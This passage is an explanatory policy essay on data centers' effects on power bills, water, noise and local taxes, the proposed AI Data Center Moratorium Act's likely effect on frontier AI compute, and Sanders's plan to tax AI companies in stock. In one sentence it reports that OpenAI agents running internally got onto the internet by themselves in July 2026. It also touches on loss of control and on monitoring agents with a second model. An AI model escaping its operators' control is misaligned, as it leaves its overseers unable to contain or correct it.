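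But capacity is only part of the cost of power. Total wholesale costs in PJM were up 46 percent in 2026 as of the monitor's August report, and data centers made up 9 percent of the total (Howland, 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*).

### What the national studies found

Data centers can also lower electricity bills. A grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer pays part of them. If the grid has spare capacity, or can add power cheaply, everyone else's share falls.

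Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that this was the usual result between 2015 and 2024. Because developers might choose states where power will stay cheap, which would make data centers look harmless, the researchers used the miles of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. These mileages help predict where data centers went and, the researchers argue, are otherwise unrelated to electricity prices after adjusting for population and the size of the economy. They estimated that each 10 percent increase in data-center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent. Capacity in the average customer's state grew by 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, which they say lowered rates by 6 percent.

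I would not rely much on the exact figure, because highways shaped where factories and suburbs grew, and both also affect what a grid costs.

The highway plan also predicts only fairly weakly where data centers went, although the researchers used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. All three researchers work or have worked at EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. It linked the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 to individual utilities' prices, and estimated that they raised residential rates by 2.1 percent, or about $3 on a $150 monthly bill. The increase was concentrated among investor-owned utilities. It was smaller where the new demand made better use of the existing grid, which fits the EPRI explanation. Both studies suggest that data centers benefit other customers when the grid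 has spare capacity and hurt them otherwise, but neither covers 2025 or 2026, when spare capacity became scarcer.

Comparisons between states can mislead, because a data center in one state can raise prices in another on the same grid. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) found no clear relationship between a state's data-center capacity and its residential prices from 2022 to 2025. In Virginia and Texas, which together have about 41 percent of the country's capacity, prices rose less than in the average state. But the largest increases were in Washington, DC, New Jersey and Maine, and both Washington and New Jersey share PJM's grid with Virginia.

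A study of New Jersey electricity bills by the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) has the same problem. It found no statistically clear increase near data centers or elsewhere in the same utility's territory. This is good evidence against large local effects, but it is much less informative about a capacity price that households across the region pay whether or not they live near a data center.

The industry's main reply is that bills have many causes. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review that the Data Center Coalition commissioned, lists several and finds no general link between growing demand and rising rates, though it notes PJM as an exception. The reply is mostly right. Residential prices rose 27 percent from 2021 to 2025 but only 6.8 percent after inflation, and in California wildfire costs alone make up about 17 percent of what utilities need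 to collect. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a figure of 267 percent from a Bloomberg analysis. That figure is the largest five-year rise in wholesale prices near some data centers, and no household's bill rose by anything like that much because of them.

Forecasts are more worrying than the record so far. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) cites a Virginia study which projected that residents could pay $150 to $450 more a year by 2040 if rate structures stayed the same and developers built as planned. AEI, a free-market think tank, replied that the Virginia research also found data centers had covered their own costs until then, but conceded that this might not last.

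### Water, noise and air

The complaint about water is weak nationally but sometimes strong locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in all of 2023, less than half of the roughly 39 billion gallons that public water systems supply each day. The power plants that serve data centers consumed about 12 times as much as the data centers themselves, but much of that water would not come from the supply of the town where a data center is located. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which studies policy for the state legislature, found in 2024 that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

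A few data centers can use a significant share of the water in a small or dry place. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Companies can use less water by recycling it or cooling with sealed systems, but some sealed systems use more electricity.

Noise complaints get less national attention but are better justified. Cooling equipment runs day and night, and its low hum carries into nearby homes. The Virginia commission found that the sound is rarely loud enough to damage hearing or break a local ordinance. But many ordinances are written for short, loud noise, such as a party, so a steady hum can make a bedroom hard to sleep in without violating them. Counties can fix much of this before construction by requiring more distance from homes and quieter equipment.

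A data center's air pollution depends on where its power comes from. Most sites have diesel generators that run only for tests and outages. Sites that burn gas because the grid can't supply them soon enough pollute more. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI began running portable gas turbines in 2024, near neighborhoods that already had heavy industrial pollution. The county didn't issue a permit for 15 of them until July 2025, and xAI maintained that temporary turbines didn't need one. Air tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they didn't measure ozone, which forms from turbine exhaust and was already a problem in the area.

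### Taxes and jobs

The best local argument for a data center is that it pays a lot of property tax without adding students to local schools. The state commission found that data centers provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities where the industry is most established. A county that gets nearly a third of its revenue this way can keep taxes on homes lower or pay for schools it otherwise couldn't afford.

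States often give some of that money back. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023. The host county collects the property tax while the whole state bears the cost of the exemption, so a project can benefit the county at the expense of the rest of the state.

Most of the jobs are in construction. According to the Virginia commission, a typical 250,000-square-foot data center needs up to 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens, around half of them contractors. A factory of similar size would usually employ many more. The industry's job totals, which run into the millions, include jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their wages, so a town can't use them to estimate how many of its residents will get a job.

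### Who organized, and who wanted the work

Most of the opposition began with residents who learned of a project from a zoning notice. By March 2025, the research project Data Center Watch had counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 states. Axios' *Data center industry ramps up pushback on cost claims* (2026) reported that developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026. Cancellations also have other causes, such as financing problems and waits for power. A developer that loses in one county may also build in another.

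National environmental groups gave these local fights a common demand. Food & Water Watch, which had campaigned against fracking for years, helped gather more than 230 organizations behind a December 2025 letter to Congress calling for a national moratorium. Their concerns about climate, water and utility bills apply to a data center regardless of what it is used for.

Unions are divided by who gets the work. Gioino notes that the building trades see data centers as a jobs bonanza. Fifty permanent jobs may disappoint a town, but an electrician can move from one site to the next for years. Teachers and call-center workers get none of that work and may fear how the AI running in the finished buildings will affect their jobs. The AFL-CIO, whose president joined Sanders to warn of AI's risks to workers, includes the electricians' union as well as the teachers', so it can demand rules on AI at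 work far more easily than a halt to construction.

### Charging large users more

The usual remedy short of a halt is a large-load tariff, a separate set of electricity rates and contract terms for very large customers. Virginia's takes effect in January 2027 and applies to customers of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, that need 25 megawatts or more. They will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve, and at least 60 percent of the generation capacity, whether they use it or not. If a data center closes early or never uses all the power it reserved, its owner will bear much more of the cost. Ohio has adopted a tariff with the same purpose.

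These tariffs deal well with the costs of wires and abandoned projects, but they don't stop a data center from raising the market price of power for everyone else, which may be the larger problem. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models a grid where planners coordinate new plants and lines. Even with that coordination, data-center demand raises the average wholesale price in the model from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which adds about $10 a month for a home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours.

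Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, wants to separate data centers from other buyers. Data centers would contract for their own new power plants, and PJM would hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that couldn't. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from the costs of their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that they can't keep that promise under PJM's existing rules.

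Agreeing on who should pay has proved difficult. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM planned a special purchase of backup power for the fall of 2026, then delayed it after federal regulators approved only part of the plan and questioned how it would divide the costs. In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay*, Kury (2026) doubts that anyone can calculate a fair share precisely, because it isn't clear how to measure the cost of one customer's power on a shared grid. But regulators already divide shared costs by imperfect rules, and a rough rule that charges data centers more would still help households.

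Another option is to make data centers use less electricity when the grid is most strained. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so they need much less new equipment to serve a data center that can pause during those hours.

### A fair bill would not slow frontier AI

None of these remedies would do much to slow AI development. A year's capacity for a one-gigawatt data center costs about $119 million at the capped PJM price, and would cost about $202 million at the price the July auction would have reached without the cap. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, estimates that building a data center that size costs $50 billion or more, so the extra $84 million a year is less than 0.2 percent of the construction cost. Companies spending that much care more about how soon they can get power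 than about what it costs.

A good tariff could even help the companies that run the largest data centers. Bowring argues that his separate auction would be "good for the hyperscalers" because it would get them a reliable power supply. It would also remove their neighbors' best argument for refusing them. That would be a fair settlement for households worried about their bills, but for safety advocates it would mean that the same models get trained on the same schedule, with less opposition and no new way to correct or stop them.

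## What would a national halt to data-center construction do to frontier AI?

A national halt would slow frontier AI, whereas making data centers pay their fair share for power would not. If no new AI chips went into use anywhere for a year, the world would end that year with about 40 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had. But better software would keep making the existing chips more useful, and the leading companies could take over chips that others use now. A one-year halt would probably delay the most capable models by a few months to a year. The bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed does little to ensure that anyone uses that time to make AI controllable.

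### What the bill would do

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale". A site also counts, whatever its computers are used for, if it needs more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. This second test could also cover a large supercomputer that models the weather. Twenty megawatts is small for frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research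 group that tracks chips and data centers, estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has about 1.1 gigawatts, or 55 times as much.

From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue "the construction or upgrading" of an AI data center, though finished sites could keep running. The bill doesn't define upgrading, so it's unclear whether a company could still add compute to an existing building by replacing its old chips with new ones. The bill's definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so a court might well treat new racks as an upgrade. If it didn't, companies could keep adding compute until they ran out of power and cooling at their existing sites.

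The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are "safe and effective" and don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- AI's economic gains benefit workers, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public;
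- new data centers don't raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and go ahead only where the affected community approves.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. In the meantime, the Energy Secretary would publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering topics from finances to noise, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium. The strongest sanction it lists would let the Secretary make future permits depend on compliance.

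The bill would also require the Commerce Secretary to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. No country has a full set of such laws, so the ban would at first apply to every country, including US allies.

Only the condition on product review deals with loss of control. It applies before release, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without review. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet by themselves in July 2026 were running inside the company, so a review of finished products might never have covered them.

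The sponsors have also described this condition in different ways. In March, the joint announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe products threaten. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, listed "long-term economic and social stability" instead. The change may only be one of emphasis, because the House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), keeps the original phrase, and Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm" in the release.

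### Fewer chips for training

Newer models are more capable partly because their makers used more compute, and Epoch AI estimates that the amount used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Larger data centers make this growth easier. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or increased about 3.3-fold a year. A construction freeze would immediately stop that growth in capacity.

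A single company could still increase its computing power even if the world's total stopped growing. Epoch AI found that the top labs use only a minority of the world's AI compute. A lab that used a tenth of it could double its supply by renting another tenth, if it could outbid the current users. OpenAI was already growing faster than the rest of the industry. Its computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

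A halt to construction would give an advantage to the tech oligarchs whom populists are campaigning against. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A halt would make their chips scarcer and more valuable, and protect them from newcomers who wanted to build rival data centers. University researchers and small firms would probably lose access first.

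### Fewer chips for agents and experiments

A company also needs compute after training, to serve its customers and run agents. This use may be more sensitive to a halt than training is, because newer chips are especially good at running agents. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips, which counts of raw calculations leave out. Cutting off new chips would therefore slow the growth in agents more than the compute figures suggest.

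The number of agents matters for loss of control because thousands of them working together are harder to supervise than one. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents in the near future, assuming they all run on cheap models. A freeze would lower that maximum. It would also make companies choose more carefully between selling AI to customers and using it to develop the next model. Epoch AI points out that labs need compute for the experiments that lead to better training methods as well as for training itself. A shortage could therefore slow AI research in general.

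Safety work needs compute too. Researchers use it to test models, and a company that uses a second model to watch its agents for bad behavior must pay to run both. A company short of chips might cut back on monitoring before turning away paying customers. A moratorium could prevent this by reserving compute for safety work, but the bill has no such provision.

### Better software on the same chips

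Improving software is the biggest limit on what a freeze could achieve. Engineers find ways to train smaller models to do what once required large ones, and to get more answers out of each chip. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

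In some cases, the price of AI has fallen much faster. According to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), an OpenAI model in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

These figures measure the cost of matching performance that some model has already reached, not how fast the best model would improve during a freeze. They still matter for safety, because a capability that is dangerous in a few companies' hands becomes harder to control once many people can afford it. A freeze on construction would do almost nothing to stop the capabilities of existing models from becoming that affordable.

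A shortage of chips could even lead companies to put more effort into running models efficiently. Epoch AI expects that this may happen in a shortage that could arrive without any moratorium. It also expects small, cheap models to quickly match today's best ones.

### A one-year freeze in numbers

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity grows at the same rate. A world that starts the year with 100 units of AI compute would then end it with roughly 250, or with 100 under a complete year-long freeze.

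The second estimate is the 13-fold fall in costs, part of which comes from cheaper hardware, which a freeze would block. Roodman and Bye estimate that costs fell six times as fast as the price of compute. If this compares growth rates, compute gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year (13 to the power of one-sixth). Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves a gain of about 8.5-fold from everything else, mainly software.

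| | Start of year | End of year, no freeze | End of year, freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute in use | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Work per unit of compute, at today's level of performance | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total work at that level | 100 | about 2,100 | 850 |

At the end of a twelve-month freeze, AI can do 60 percent less work than it could have done without one, but still more than eight times as much as when the freeze began. Without a freeze, companies would have reached that level in a little over eight months, so on this measure the freeze delays them by less than four months.

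The result depends heavily on the pace of software progress, which is hard to measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that costs fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 25-fold on another. With those figures, the same calculation gives delays of about seven months and three months. The calculation also assumes that software would improve just as fast without new chips. If a shortage of compute for experiments slowed it down, the delay would be longer, up to a full year if software stopped improving altogether.

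There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Prices reflect competition and profit margins as well as efficiency. The measure covers work that today's models can do, but the danger may come from a model that can do something new. The table also assumes that the freeze is worldwide and complete, and the real one would be neither.

### Building abroad, and the China objection

Without export controls, a company that couldn't build data centers in Virginia could build them in the Persian Gulf or Southeast Asia, and safety advocates would gain very little. The bill's sponsors anticipated this. Their export ban, the most important part of the bill for preventing loss of control, would keep American companies from shipping their chips to a country that hadn't adopted its own safeguards.

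The export ban would still have gaps. Nothing in the bill would stop American labs from renting chips that are already abroad. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and might never pass through the US, so the ban would depend on how far American law could reach into sales between other countries. The US government already claims authority over many foreign-made chips that rely on American technology, but enforcing it is difficult. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. That is less than a tenth of the capital cost of New Carlisle, which Epoch AI puts at $35 billion, so smuggling on this scale couldn't replace American construction. But a worldwide ban would create many more buyers willing to pay smugglers.

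Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a moratorium "idiocy". The most common argument against one is that China would keep building data centers while the US stopped.

China starts far behind the United States in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Horinger's capacity grew 2.5-fold a year and Colossus 2's didn't grow at all, Horinger would need nearly three years to catch up. Comparing two sites doesn't show each country's total capacity, but the gap is large enough that a one-year halt wouldn't give China the lead in hardware.

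America's lead over China is much smaller in models than in chips. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the best open-weight models are Chinese. A freeze that delayed American companies by four months could erase that lead, even though China had far fewer chips.

People who mainly fear Chinese military power would see losing the American lead over China as a serious harm. But the lead helps prevent loss of control only if the leader uses it to be careful, and American companies have mostly used theirs to move faster. Slowing the leading companies would still delay the most dangerous systems, whoever eventually built them. However, a freeze that turned a clear American lead into a close race could make both sides less careful, which would be a serious safety problem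 too.

The bill quotes two executives who would support slowing down on certain conditions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic made his support depend on other countries doing the same. The bill would have the US pause first and use chips as leverage over other countries. This might work on allies that need American chips and have few of their own, but it is much weaker against China because the US already restricts what China can buy. Stewart notes that China is more exposed than the US to disruptions in the chip supply chain, but China may respond to that risk by making more of its own chips.

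### Why freeze buildings?

The best argument for freezing construction is that a building using as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. By contrast, a rule about how a company trains its models is difficult to enforce, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one look the same from outside. Epoch AI already tracks data centers under construction from satellite images and permits, even though it can't compel anyone to cooperate. Federal inspectors could do much better, and they would know where to look because a handful of companies own most of the chips.

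A national halt would also stop developers from avoiding local moratoriums by moving to another county. More than 100 communities had enacted moratoriums by March 2026, according to Sanders's office.

The second advantage is bargaining power. When Congress does nothing about AI, companies can carry on as they like, so their lobbyists only have to prevent laws from passing. Under a moratorium, every month without a new law would cost the companies money, so they would need Congress to act. Repeal would also be difficult, because it would have to pass both the House and the Senate, 41 senators could block it with a filibuster, and a president who supported the freeze could veto it.

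But Congress could also end the moratorium without meeting the bill's conditions, because one Congress can't bind a later one. It could pass a deal that lowered power bills and guaranteed union jobs but left out the review of AI products. Companies would gladly accept that deal, since local disputes over power costs show that fair bills hardly affect their plans. Safety advocates who backed the bill for its leverage would have to stop their own allies from using that leverage to win something else.

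The bill would also give Congress time to debate the rules, as Sanders told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Congress could hold hearings and write a law within a few months if it wanted one. Solving the technical problem of controlling a system more capable than its makers would take longer, and nobody knows how much longer. Sanders has since proposed a more direct approach, a pause on advanced models themselves.

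### Vague terms and a sudden restart

Nat Purser, a technology-policy advocate, fairly criticized the bill as a "grab bag". Its conditions combine the demands of unions, environmental groups, consumer advocates and people who fear extinction, and several are almost impossible to satisfy as written. For example, any large building that runs on electricity will do some harm to the environment, and no policy can ensure that AI displaces no workers.

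The vagueness matters most for safety. "Safe and effective" is the standard that US regulators use for drugs, and it works there because a company tests a drug for a particular disease and measures the results. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and evaluators can't yet prove that it will behave well when it has a real chance to escape control. A regulator could read "safe" strictly enough to approve no frontier models, or loosely enough to approve every model that refused to give bomb-making instructions. Congress often sets a broad standard and leaves the details to an agency, but this bill creates no agency, so a later law would have to settle almost everything that safety advocates care about.

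Another objection is that progress would jump as soon as the freeze ended. If chipmakers kept producing during the year and companies stored their output, the world could go from 100 units of compute to 250 as fast as workers could install the chips. Much of the delay would then quickly disappear, and researchers would have less time to learn from each generation of models before the next arrived.

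This danger is real but limited for a one-year freeze. Companies would have little reason to buy chips that they couldn't install at home or ship abroad, especially since newer chips would soon make them obsolete. Chipmakers would probably cut production, and restarting construction would take time. The gap after one year would also be only 2.5-fold, while the compute used for frontier training grows fivefold in a normal year. A long freeze would be more dangerous. After five years, the old trend would have produced nearly a hundred times as much compute as was in use, and software would have improved throughout.

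The bill has no end date, which makes this worse, but its conditions for ending the freeze are a partial answer. If Congress kept to them, building would resume only once federal review was in place and communities could refuse new sites, so the restart would be slower. The bill doesn't limit how much new capacity could come online each year after the freeze, and Congress could improve it by adding such a limit.

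### The risk of a recession

Data-center construction has become a large part of the US economy. AI-related investment made up around half of US GDP growth in 2025, according to Futurism. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Wants To Pause New Data Centers* (2025) put planned spending on AI infrastructure at about $7 trillion worldwide, 40 percent of it in the US, and noted that many analysts thought the boom was holding up an otherwise weak economy.

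In late November 2026, news outlets reported that Sanders had accepted the risk of a recession. *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026) appeared on the conservative site Townhall. The remark came from an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, quoted in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026). When the interviewer raised the claim that stopping all AI data centers tomorrow would cause an immediate recession, Sanders answered that the companies should have thought about that before investing so much in a technology they admit could be dangerous. He said he was "more than aware" of how much the economy depends on AI, and added, "Reap what you sow."

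The headlines slightly overstate what Sanders said. He didn't dispute that a recession would follow, but in the quoted remarks he didn't say his bill would cause one. He was also asked about stopping data centers altogether, while the bill would let existing ones run.

A halt to construction could plausibly cause a recession. Investment adds to growth when it rises from one year to the next and subtracts from growth when it falls, and a freeze would remove most of the existing spending on data centers. US output would fall by less than spending, since much of the money goes to imported chips, which don't count toward output. But workers at every unfinished site would be sent home on the day the bill took effect, and falling share prices could then hurt the rest of the economy.

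One reply is that the boom may end in a recession even without a freeze. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, told CNN that heavy investment in a new technology always plateaus and then falls, and that the open question was how severe the recession would be. If he is right, a freeze would do less additional economic harm, though it would bring the recession sooner and Congress would get the blame.

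Congress could also reduce the shock by letting companies finish sites they had already started. This would weaken the freeze, because those sites would supply much of the compute due to come online over the next year or two. But a gentler freeze might last longer. If unemployment jumped in the first few months, it would be hard to keep the 41 senators needed to block a repeal, and safety advocates could lose both the moratorium and much of the public support for trying something similar again.

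## What would taxing and part-owning AI companies change?

Making AI companies pay a tax in stock would change who gets rich from AI, and might change who decides what the companies do. The bill Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026 would give the public half of every large AI company and half the votes. A public commission would choose directors, who could oppose something dangerous even when it was profitable. But nothing would require them to, and households that received a yearly payment from AI companies might resent anything that slowed those companies down. The promised payment of $1,000 a person also depends on dividends, and some of the best-known AI companies have no profits from which to pay them.

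### Who decides, and who gains

Sanders's complaint about "Big Tech oligarchs" is partly about money. According to his office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans together own more than $2.9 trillion, which is more than the bottom 59 percent of US households own. His office calls all eight AI oligarchs.

Sanders's larger complaint is that a few owners have the power to decide how fast to build AI, which jobs to replace with it and who shares in the gains, and the people who live with the results can't vote them out. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he therefore argues for taking stock, which he calls "far more valuable" than a share of the profits. A government with voting stock can take part in the owners' decisions instead of only taxing the profits afterward.

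Sanders also argues that the public has already earned its half by producing what AI models learn from. This includes books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations produced over generations, and companies used most of it without asking or paying. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". On this view, a tax on AI stock reclaims something the companies took.

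The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* disputes that training AI on public data makes the gains a public resource. Sanders's frequent comparison with oil is weak. Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, but no government owned the world's books. If AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, a programmer in India also has as good a claim to the gains as one in Ohio, but only Americans would get the payments.

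The claim about power is stronger because it doesn't depend on who owned the training data. If a few companies' decisions could put millions of people out of work, or produce AI that acts independently with catastrophic results (a fear Sanders raises in the same article), those people can reasonably demand a say. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes on similar grounds. But regulation could also give people a say, so the argument doesn't by itself show that the public should own the companies.

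### How a company pays in stock

Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, proposed the idea of taxing AI companies in shares in *Sharing the Algorithm*. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay the tax by issuing new shares. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would give the Treasury 100 new ones. Someone who had owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. The Treasury would own half of every class of stock, including any shares with extra votes, so no founder could outvote the public.

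Sanders' tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, the chips and equipment inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That is much broader than his description of it as a tax on "the largest AI companies". Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies affected. The definition of robotics probably also covers a manufacturer of self-driving tractors.

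Companies that also do other things would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the public would get half of that business only. The split would be extremely hard for a company like Google, which uses AI in its search engine and runs both on the same computers. Axios compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998.

The "one-time" tax would also recur in practice, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $900 billion, half of it public, and raises $100 billion by selling new shares. It is now worth $1 trillion, so the public's half has grown from $450 billion to $500 billion without the public paying anything. The new investors own the $100 billion of shares they bought, which leaves the earlier private owners with $400 billion, $50 billion less than before. In effect, half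 of any money a company raised by selling shares would go to the public. Paying employees in stock would become more expensive for the same reason.

### Can the fund pay $1,000 a person?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's share prices, but doesn't list the companies it counted. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 342 million people, so the basic arithmetic is right. The payment would shrink in proportion if share prices fell.

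| Change in share prices | Value of the fund | 5 percent a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 |
| Down 25 percent | $5.25 trillion | $263 billion | $768 |
| Down 50 percent | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $512 |
| Down 80 percent | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 |

The bill itself would probably lower share prices. The $7 trillion estimate assumes that investors would value the companies just as highly after the government had split them up and appointed directors who could put other goals ahead of profit. And if all of the $350 billion went on payments to individuals, none would be left for the health care, education and housing that Sanders wants the fund to support eventually.

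The harder problem is finding the money. Sanders told reporters it would come from the dividends companies pay their shareholders (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Private shareholders would own the other half of the stock and receive the same dividend per share, so companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't profitable, and when a reporter asked what would happen if that continued, Sanders answered, "We will see what happens" (Munis, *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, 2026).

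The fund could raise cash by selling shares, but each sale would reduce the public's votes. If the fund sold 5 percent of its holdings each year, the public's stake would shrink from half of each company to about 30 percent after ten years. Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell its stock at all. The bill's wording is less clear, since it provides only that no payout "shall require" a sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz assume in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that sales would be possible.

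Congress would also have to vote to fund the payment, even though the bill authorizes it to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value, minus running costs.

Sanders is right that taxpayers wouldn't risk money buying the stock, because the public would get it for free. But Axios notes that many of the private shareholders who would lose half their stake are ordinary people saving for retirement. A worker with a large pension invested in technology companies could lose more than the public fund paid them. Someone with no savings would gain, which Sanders would probably see as the purpose of the tax.

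### Confiscation or tax?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan "straight up confiscation of property" (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half a company's stock would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation.

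Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that this is a tax, and that governments may collect taxes in things other than money. In 1929, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. That case helps justify the form of payment, but oyster shells, unlike the shares in this proposal, didn't give the government half the votes on how to run a company.

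Another difficulty is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and courts have treated taxes on property as direct. This may be why the bill calls the tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". But any company above the threshold would owe half its stock, regardless of how much AI activity it carried out, so the tax looks a lot like one on property and courts could well strike it down.

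The main economic objection is that the government would stop regulating AI companies impartially. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, warns that companies could use their public directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, and that customers might choose the supplier with the best connections in Washington. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would have a reason to keep these companies from failing. The bill prohibits using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money, and with trillions of dollars at stake it would be tempted to.

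Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a law that treats every company alike carries less risk of favoritism than private deals with a president. They have a point, because those deals are already happening.

### Smaller stakes and ordinary taxes

Altman met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should own some AI stock, but not half. By July, he was suggesting that each leading American developer give 5 percent of its stock to a fund modeled on Alaska's, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part. Even if every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent, the fund would be worth $700 billion and could pay each American about $100 a year. In an interview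 published by Newsday, Sanders called such offers an attempt to "buy off the public".

The Trump administration has taken stakes in more than two dozen companies, including about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for a federal grant. It has discussed similar deals with AI companies, which would hand over shares voluntarily. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump explaining that if Americans benefit from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect such deals to give the public money but no voting power in the companies, and call them a way for companies to bribe Trump to hold off on regulation.

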